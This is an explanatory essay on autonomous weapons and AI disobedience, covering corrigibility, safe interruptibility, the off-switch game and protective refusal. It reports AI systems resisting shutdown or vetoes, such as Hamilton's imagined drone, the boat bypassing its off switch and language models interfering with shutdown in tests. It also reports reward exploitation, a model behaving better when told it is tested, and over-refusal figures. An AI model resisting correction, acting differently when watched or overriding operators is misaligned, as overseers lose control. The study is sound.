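Some weapons now fly without any communication link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators found an AI computer in the wreckage but no radio, according to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* explains that people had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software chose what to hit. It missed and exploded nearby. Nobody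 could give the drone an order once it was on its way, so it was not disobeying anyone. Unlike Hamilton's imaginary drone, which fought its operator's veto, this one was built without a veto.

The training condition is hardest to meet for software that learns by trial and error, because it has to attack the operator or tower by chance in simulation and score better afterwards. A programmer must have included an operator or tower that the drone can destroy, and made the vetoes stop when it does. A simulator for practising attacks on missile sites has little need for either feature. Developers of AI pilots did use reinforcement learning in 2023, and their software had already exploited gaps in its scoring, such as by making head-on gun attacks in DARPA's simulated contest. But Hamilton denied that the Air Force had tested armed AI in the way he described. No armed force is publicly known to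 have done so since, although much of this work is secret.

The delivery-robot experiment suggests that this last condition may matter less in future. The experiment used ready-made models whose only task was to deliver a package. If a manufacturer used a general-purpose model to plan a weapon's missions, the model might treat a person as an obstacle even though nobody had rewarded it for attacking an operator.

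### Should such a result end a programme?

*Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) argues that if the simulation had really taken place, the Air Force should have fixed the problem and continued. Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, points out that armed forces test weapons to find dangerous behaviour before anyone depends on them. A drone that fired on its operator would fail the review required by Directive 3000.09, so finding the fault in simulation would mean that testing had worked.

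Wood also fears that developers will hide faults if each one brings calls to cancel the weapon. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line. They got home, and engineers soon corrected the software. Wood suggests that a manufacturer afraid of cancellation might have quietly kept the jets away from the date line until a war forced them to cross it. He accepts that a programme may have to end if its developers cannot remove a danger or reduce it enough.

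Wood is right that one bad simulation is a poor reason to cancel a weapon, since it hurts nobody and exposes a fault while fixing it is still cheap. He is less convincing about why people hide faults, because in the Ajax programme the pressure to play down warnings came largely from a delivery target, not from campaigners.

His argument also relies on tests that can find the fault. In Hamilton's story, the first repair left the drone with the same reason to interfere. In a simulator without a tower, the repaired drone would have seemed to behave perfectly. Software may also behave better when told it is being tested. In a scene where a man was beating a warehouse worker, GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when its instructions were only to deliver the package. When the instructions also said that this was a simulation, it shot him in one of ten.

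*US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone*, by the campaign against autonomous weapons Stop Killer Robots, accepts that no simulation took place but argues that the scenario still shows an urgent need for international law to ensure "meaningful human control". Wood replies that this slightly misses the point, because the imaginary drone was under human control and its operator could stop any attack.

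But an operator has little control if the drone can score more by removing the veto. A law that only required a veto would permit the drone in the story, so lawmakers would also have to require that the weapon cannot fire once it loses its operator. The campaigners' evidence is weak, because a thought experiment cannot show how often real weapons would behave like this. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a much stronger argument for binding rules. Such rules could restrict the weapons that armies use while still allowing the testing that Wood defends, in which developers look for faults in simulation.

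Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a plan to develop an international instrument on these weapons over two years. The experts drafting it may recommend making it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules, and under the convention's consensus rule any one of its 128 parties can block them.

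## How a scripted failsafe differs from deliberate disobedience

Hamilton's imaginary drone attacked its operator because the operator's vetoes cost it points. Nothing suggests that any machine in the real tests, from SWORDS to the drone boats, had a reason of that kind, though several did things that nobody had ordered. Four questions help to separate a scripted failsafe from a fault and from deliberate disobedience:

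1. Did engineers write and review the response beforehand?
2. Does a fixed measurement, such as a height or a temperature, trigger it?
3. Does the system represent the order and act against it to serve a goal? To represent an order, the software must hold information about what a person has told it to do and use that information in choosing its actions.
4. Can a person still overrule it?

SWORDS has two rows in the table because its movements had different causes.

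| Event | Written and reviewed beforehand? | Fixed trigger? | Against an order, to serve a goal? | Could a person overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III shuts down in its silo, 2021 | Yes | Yes, a fault in the countdown sequence | No | Unclear during that countdown |
| X-47B breaks off its landing | Yes | Yes, the failure of one of three computers | No | Yes, its operator sent it to another airfield |
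| F-16 pulls up automatically | Yes | Yes, a predicted path too close to the ground | No | Yes, the pilot has an override |
| SWORDS moves because of a loose wire or broken solder | No | No | No | Unclear |
| SWORDS slides down a slope | The motor cut-off was, but not the slide | Yes, the motor's temperature | No | Unclear |
| Drone hits the *Chancellorsville* | No | No | No | The order to turn had no effect |
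| Towed drone boat drives off | Yes, but for a boat that was free to move | Yes, an object within 80 metres | No sign of it | Not by the towboat's captain |

An act is deliberate disobedience only if the answer to the third question is yes. The F-16 comes closest because it pulls up while its pilot is still flying towards the ground, but its software responds to the predicted path, not to the pilot's intentions.

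The *Chancellorsville* drone and the badly wired SWORDS robots malfunctioned. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, calls this *perceived disobedience* and gives the example of a factory robot arm that stops because of a faulty motor. The towed boat is harder to place, because the first three questions have much the same answers for it as for the X-47B, but only the aircraft's designers had planned for the situation it was in. A review of a scripted response therefore has to cover the situations in which the response should never start.

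Testers can investigate whether a system disobeyed deliberately by repeating the run in simulation and changing one thing at a time. Suppose a boat turns for the shore after its operator orders it to hold its position. If it also turns when nobody gives the order, the order didn't cause the turn. If it turns only when holding its position would keep it from a target, and obeys once the testers remove the target, it is probably disobeying deliberately.

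### When the software has learned to refuse

Learned software is harder to classify. Suppose developers train a drone's neural network by deducting points whenever the drone flies at people, whatever its orders. An operator later directs it at a boat with people on deck, and it turns away. The developers reviewed the scoring and the test results, but nobody programmed the turn or chose a measurement to trigger it. The equipment around the neural network determines whether a person can overrule the drone.

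The answer to the third question depends on what the network has learned. It may turn away from anything that looks like a person, regardless of the order, which is more like a reflex. Or it may weigh the order against the lost points and reject it, which would be deliberate disobedience. Repeated runs could distinguish the two, but only in situations the testers thought to try. A test crew should treat either response as unscripted.

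Planning software can fall between a scripted failsafe and deliberate disobedience. In *R-HTN* (2026), designers give an agent a set of directives. If a user's command would break one of them, the software looks for another plan that achieves what the user wanted. The software works out its own response to a prohibition that people wrote. It also represents the command and departs from it, so the answer to the third question is yes.

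### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Unscripted behaviour would be less dangerous if a machine never gained anything by resisting a stop. Researchers have tried to work out mathematically how to build such a machine. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine *corrigible* if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
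- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds other machines.

They think that failure to achieve this in a highly autonomous machine would be reason enough to abandon a project.

The paper "Corrigibility" considers a simplified case, a machine with a shutdown button. The machine must shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, ensure that any machines it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. A simple scoring rule fails one of the requirements about the press. If shutting down scores lower than working, the machine has an incentive to keep people away from the button. If shutting down scores higher, it has an incentive to get people to press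 the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

One remedy, called *utility indifference*, adds a correction to the score for shutting down:

correction = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected score for shutting down.

If the machine expects 50 points from working and 5 from shutting down, a correction of 45 points is added for shutting down, so both are worth 50. The machine then has no reason to give up even a few points to change the chance that someone presses the button. Giving Hamilton's drone points for the vetoed sites it left alone was a crude version of the same idea.

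Soares and colleagues show that the remedy fails in two ways. Because the correction makes up for whatever the machine would lose in a shutdown, the machine has no reason to keep its own shutdown working. It also has no reason to make other machines obey the button. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make that machinery shut down on command. A drone that launched smaller drones would likewise have no reason to make sure that an abort reached them.

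In the second failure, the machine gains by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck, which breaks the rule against causing the press. Suppose it will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But suppose the machine builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if it isn't pressed is 10. The correction raises the score for shutting down to 10 as well, so the machine gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

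These difficulties extend beyond one formula. According to a later proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no machine that maximises a single combined score can meet all five requirements across a broad class of problems, in which the machine can also tamper with its own rewards. The proof does not rule out designs that avoid combining everything into one score.

Shutting down is also hard to define. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine operating heavy equipment could endanger people nearby if it let go of the controls immediately. The X-47B had the same problem when it broke off its landing.

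### Safe interruptibility

Software that learns by trial and error creates another difficulty, because each stop can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time. When it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, and it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a job outside is now worth an average of

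0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points,

which is less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the person never meant to discourage it from going out. Software that learned in this way could also learn to disable its stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and keeping it from distorting the robot's estimates. Q-learning, a common learning method, already does this. It values each step by the best action that could follow, so going outside keeps its full value even if somebody then forces the robot back in. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so the forced returns lower the value of going out. Making Sarsa learn from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption corrects this.

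The proof has an awkward condition. The robot must keep trying every action in every situation, so a stop button that worked every time could prevent it from learning properly. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the button works in a given situation is at most

1 − 1/√n

after n visits to that situation. This is 90 percent after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. Such a button is acceptable in a simulator but not on a range with people nearby.

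The proof for these two methods also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, which is impossible for a drone that has crashed. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for much more general settings, but only for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. They did not know whether every learning method could easily be made safe, including *policy search*, which adjusts the controller directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They also left open how a machine should prepare for a stop known in advance.

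### The off-switch game

A different approach gives the machine a reason to seek a person's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, leaving the human free to stop it.

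Suppose an uncrewed boat could take a short cut through a channel. The channel has a 0.6 probability of being empty, in which case the short cut gains the operator 10 points, and a 0.4 probability of having divers in it, in which case the short cut loses the operator 20 points. The operator knows whether divers are there, but the boat does not have this information.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
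- Stopping is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the operator allows the short cut if the channel is empty and stops the boat if it is not.

The boat does best by leaving its off switch alone, even without a special reward for doing so, because the operator's decision is useful information that the boat would lose by disabling the switch.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) states that the argument holds only if the machine is properly uncertain about its objective and treats the human's decisions as reasonably good evidence about that objective. If the boat's software is certain that the short cut is worth 10, waiting cannot improve the result, and any chance of a mistaken stop makes it worse.

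An unreliable human can have the same effect. Suppose the chance of an empty channel is 0.9. Acting at once is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting for an operator who is always right is worth 9, but if the operator chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth only

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8.

The boat's software now calculates that it should bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a milder assumption, that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. A weapon whose software assigns high confidence to its own estimates could be more dangerous when the operator is tired or poorly informed, because the software might underrate the operator's judgement.

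Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose anything useful to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. If the machine had another source of information, it could also disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. The game also has no penalty for waiting, whereas the officers on the *Chancellorsville* had only seconds to decide.

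Soares and colleagues had raised a more basic objection the year before. A machine can be uncertain about its goal and still have the wrong method of learning it. In their example, a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

### How likely is resistance?

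Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, has proved a more pessimistic theorem about machines that have consistent preferences and care only about what follows, not about whether they have tampered with their shutdown button. Such a machine will try to prevent a shutdown whenever it expects a better outcome from running, and try to cause a shutdown whenever it expects a worse one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such theorems show that people would struggle to shut down a machine on the verge of a catastrophe. A request to stop is information that should make the machine less confident that carrying on is a good idea. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when its owner asks. This argument works for a machine that gives weight to what people want, but Hamilton's drone did not do so.

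Thorstad also warns that safeguards against resistance can reduce a system's performance. Cullen and colleagues trained simple programs to collect coins on a grid while remaining neutral between short and long games. This neutrality removes a reason to resist shutdown, but such a program will pass up the longer game about half the time, however many extra coins it could collect there.

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, although clearer instructions usually reduced or ended this. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would require the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

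Writing a requirement does not guarantee that a trained model will follow it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that AI differs from ordinary machines because it may be able to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Nobody can yet guarantee a stop from inside the software, so people should limit beforehand what the machine can do and add outside controls that work without its cooperation. Missile ranges already do this with flight termination systems.

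### The case for protective disobedience

Some researchers want machines to refuse certain orders, and their usual model is the guide dog. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) describes how a dog may refuse its blind handler's order to step into a crossing if obeying would endanger the handler. By refusing, the dog serves the handler's purpose, which is to get across safely.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a simple version into a robot. Before it accepts an order, its software should check five things: whether the robot knows how to carry out the order, is physically able to, is free to do so now, and owes obedience to the person who gave it, and whether the action would break a rule such as one against causing harm.

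In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface and a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected nothing to stand on ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot refused again because walking was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked forward.

In this case, the answer to all four questions is yes. Engineers wrote the rule and a sonar reading triggered it. The robot represented the order and refused it to avoid harm, and the person could still change the outcome. So a response can be both scripted and disobedient. Some critics argue that a machine can't really disobey if its developers programmed it to refuse. Mirsky replies that it disobeys its user, not its developers. This seems right, because the operator has the same problem when the machine rejects an order, however the refusal came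 about.

The demonstration was modest. The robot avoided harm only to itself, though its rule covered harm to anyone. Briggs and Scheutz describe no way for it to check the promise, so someone could have lied and made it walk off the edge. They had written the robot's explanations by hand and had not yet tested the robot systematically.

*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) uses the term *rebel agents* for systems that can oppose the goals or plans people assign to them, or the behaviour of others. Such an agent might object for reasons of ethics or safety, or because the plan would not achieve its purpose. The paper acknowledges that an agent able to justify its rebellion could do so sincerely or deceptively, a risk that matters a great deal in testing. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) extends the idea to software that refuses, reinterprets or safely changes an instruction when moral obligations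 conflict.

Mirsky's version puts more weight on understanding what the person is trying to do. It has five steps, which a guide robot might follow like this:

1. It has a standing goal, to keep its handler safe.
2. It receives an order to take the next turning, which is safe in itself.
3. It infers the handler's plan, which is to cross the road further on.
4. It checks the plan against the standing goal and finds that the handler cannot cross there safely.
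5. It suggests another route or asks what the handler wants. If it has to, it refuses.

The third step separates this from an ordinary interlock. An interlock would block the robot at the kerb, but a robot that infers the plan can object while there is still an easy alternative. It can also infer the wrong plan and object to a journey that nobody intended to make.

Mirsky accepts that the most autonomous forms of disobedience remain largely out of reach. An example would be a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. On a missile range, the same behaviour could be self-defeating. If a drone crossed a destruct line to avoid a fishing boat, the safety officer would see only an aircraft leaving its permitted area and would have to destroy it.

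### Disciplined initiative in weapons

Armed forces have a tradition of justified disobedience. In an interview for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs agreed that robots could be modelled on soldiers, who must follow orders but also use their judgement about illegal ones.

Hill and Thompson (2016), who both taught at the US Army War College, want to hold autonomous weapons to a similar standard. In *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind*, they propose a "disciplined initiative" test, in which commanders would give a team of robots orders that did not suit the conditions. The robots would have to decide whether to follow the orders or find another approach. They might exceed an order to achieve something more valuable, or refuse one because it was illegal, immoral or too risky.

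The robots would have no contact with their commanders during the test. This is realistic, because a weapon with a working radio can ask for new orders, but it means nobody could overrule a robot's refusal, and an ordinary refusal is tolerable because someone can. Hill and Thompson also want costly robots to have a desire for self-preservation that they can set aside when necessary. Soares and colleagues would see this desire as an incentive that a corrigible machine, one that accepts correction and shutdown, must not have.

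Wood connects the proposal to Hamilton's story. A drone that kills its operator has clearly failed, but it has also found its own way to complete its mission, which is part of what Hill and Thompson are asking for. The same ability could protect people or endanger them, depending on which goal the machine prioritizes.

In none of the weapons tests from Bikini to the drone wingman flights did a machine protect people by knowingly defying an order. The advocates of protective disobedience give no example either. Briggs and Scheutz worked with a laboratory robot, Mirsky's examples do not include a weapons test, and Hill and Thompson proposed a test but did not run it. A case may still exist in obscure or secret records.

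### Predictability, blame and testing

People who work near a machine need to know what it will do, and one that may refuse orders is less predictable. Mirsky concedes that an unexpected refusal can damage trust even when it turns out well. The proposed remedy is for designers to define clearly when the machine may refuse and to make it able to explain itself. Explanations help before a gun fires or between runs, but an operator has no time to read one while a drone is 14 seconds from a ship.

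A machine that can refuse orders also gives people a new way to deceive it. Mirsky notes that users already get around language models' safeguards by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and that someone could similarly exploit a system's ability to disobey to make it override its own safeguards. An enemy might disable a weapon by making it detect civilians who are not there. Mirsky therefore recommends a second layer of protection around the refusal mechanism, which designers would also have to test.

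Refusals also make blame harder to assign. If a robot refuses an order and someone dies as a result, the operator can blame the robot and the manufacturer can blame the operator. Mirsky proposes that human designers keep control of the thresholds at which a machine may intervene. The decision can then be traced to a person, and the official who accepts a weapon's risks could also sign for its refusal rules. This works less well for learned refusals, which may have no threshold to sign for.

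Testing may be the hardest problem, because the orders that a machine ought to refuse are rare. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a robot refuses 99 percent of dangerous orders and mistakenly refuses 1 percent of safe ones. In 100,000 orders, it will refuse 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The share of its refusals that are mistaken is

999 ÷ (999 + 99) ≈ 91 percent.

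Operators would soon learn to override a robot that kept refusing safe orders, as F-16 pilots would have switched off an automatic pull-up that kept interrupting them. To bring mistaken refusals down to half of all refusals, the robot could wrongly refuse only about 1 safe order in 1,000. Testers can stage dangerous orders with dummies or in simulation, but they also need to give the robot very many safe orders to measure how often it wrongly refuses.

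Mirsky would start with controlled environments and fully cooperative tasks such as guiding, before moving to harder fields like law enforcement. Weapons are harder still, since people disagree about whom the machine should protect. A narrower rule, under which the machine may refuse an order to move or fire but never an order to stop, would be easier to test. Like a needless abort, a mistaken refusal to fire usually wastes only a test run. For an aircraft in flight, "stop" would have to mean a manoeuvre the test team had chosen beforehand, such as climbing away from the ship and waiting for instructions.
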